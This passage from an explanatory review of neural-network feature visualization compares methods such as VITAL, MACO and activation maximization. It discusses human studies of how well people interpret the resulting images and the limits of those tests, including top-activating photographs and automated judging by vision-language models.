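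In another experiment, Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set. CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6 to 47.3 percent, although the class unit was the same. The ResNet50 still put 99.9 percent of the images in the intended class. So the choice of photographs strongly affects how recognizable the images are, but this effect doesn't show up in the ResNet50's own classifications.

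The low figures for MACO are also puzzling, because in MACO's own tests six other classifiers recognized between 82 and 97 percent of the pictures made from a ResNetV2. The two sets of tests used different networks and image sizes, but the difference in scores is large enough to suggest that they depend heavily on how researchers set up a method. Comparisons by the inventors of a rival method therefore deserve some caution.

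VITAL also did best in a study with 58 people. They rated how well pictures matched a class name or a set of reference photographs, and described other pictures in their own words. Their descriptions of VITAL pictures were closer to the correct class names, which shows that people could recognize what was in them. But matching pictures to reference photographs is a weak test of VITAL, because it builds its pictures from such photographs.

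A smaller study with 42 people used the occlusion task. For nine hidden units, accuracy was 95.2 percent with VITAL, 88.9 percent with MACO and 87.3 percent with Google's method. For four class outputs, it was 100, 92.9 and 90.5 percent, respectively. The class-output figures match 42, 39 and 38 correct answers out of 42, so VITAL may have beaten MACO by only three answers on that part of the test.

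Google's method had reached just 67 percent in the 2021 experiment, so this study's questions were probably much easier. The reported results don't include a group that saw only photographs or a group that saw no reference images, so we can't tell how much any of the pictures helped. People found VITAL's pictures of complex scenes, such as an ambulance, harder to interpret and had little confidence in some of its pictures of hidden units.

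### Methods and tests in 2026

Researchers still make optimized images, and they now compare them with real ones more often. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the method to features that a sparse autoencoder found inside a diffusion model. For one feature, the search produced a human figure from different random starts, and the dataset examples that activated the feature also contained human figures. This worked at two of the three stages of image generation where the feature was most active, but at the third the search produced plain images.

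Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, concludes that simple activation maximization isn't enough to give visual insight into networks that classify medical images. He also reports that accuracy could rise while the pictures became harder to interpret.

Extreme activations also remain a problem. Bladon and Bent found that images optimized for a face region in their model of the visual cortex produced about four times as much predicted activity as a photograph of a face. They call such images "super-stimuli" rather than typical examples.

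Zhou and colleagues object to top-activating photographs as well, because a small change in the cutoff can change which photographs one sees. The distribution from which they sample images instead is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of a natural image, $s(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high activations. Suppose 70 percent of images have an activation of 0, 20 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 2. With $\beta = 1$, the shares become about 35, 27 and 37 percent. A cutoff that keeps only the images with an activation of 2 would show nothing of how the feature behaves below that. This could help with the weakness that the harder questions revealed in 2023, though only a prediction test could show whether people learn more from such samples.

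Colin and colleagues also replaced the two-photograph task with one in which people look at a new photograph and click where they think a feature is active, so there is no wrong photograph to eliminate. Other participants describe the feature in words. The researchers tested features from six vision transformers on 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored between 71 and 86, so people learned a good deal about where the features respond.

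A transformer trained on labelled images scored highest, and DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels, scored lowest. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, so people's sense that they understand a feature is evidently a poor guide to whether they can predict it.

Participants saw a MACO picture together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in those photographs, so the results don't show how much the MACO picture contributed. Testing some people with only the photographs and maps would isolate its effect.

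Tests with people are slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and they released their data to help others develop automatic measures. In the user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, participants needed 25 minutes on average to interpret two features and predict their activations.

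Some researchers now use a model to make this judgement. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to classify whether a unit responds to one visual feature or several, based on the 20 images that activate it most and maps of where it is active. This makes it practical to check many more units, but it reintroduces the problem of judging a unit by its most extreme images. It also tests only whether those images have something in common, which is much easier to determine than how the unit will respond to a new image.
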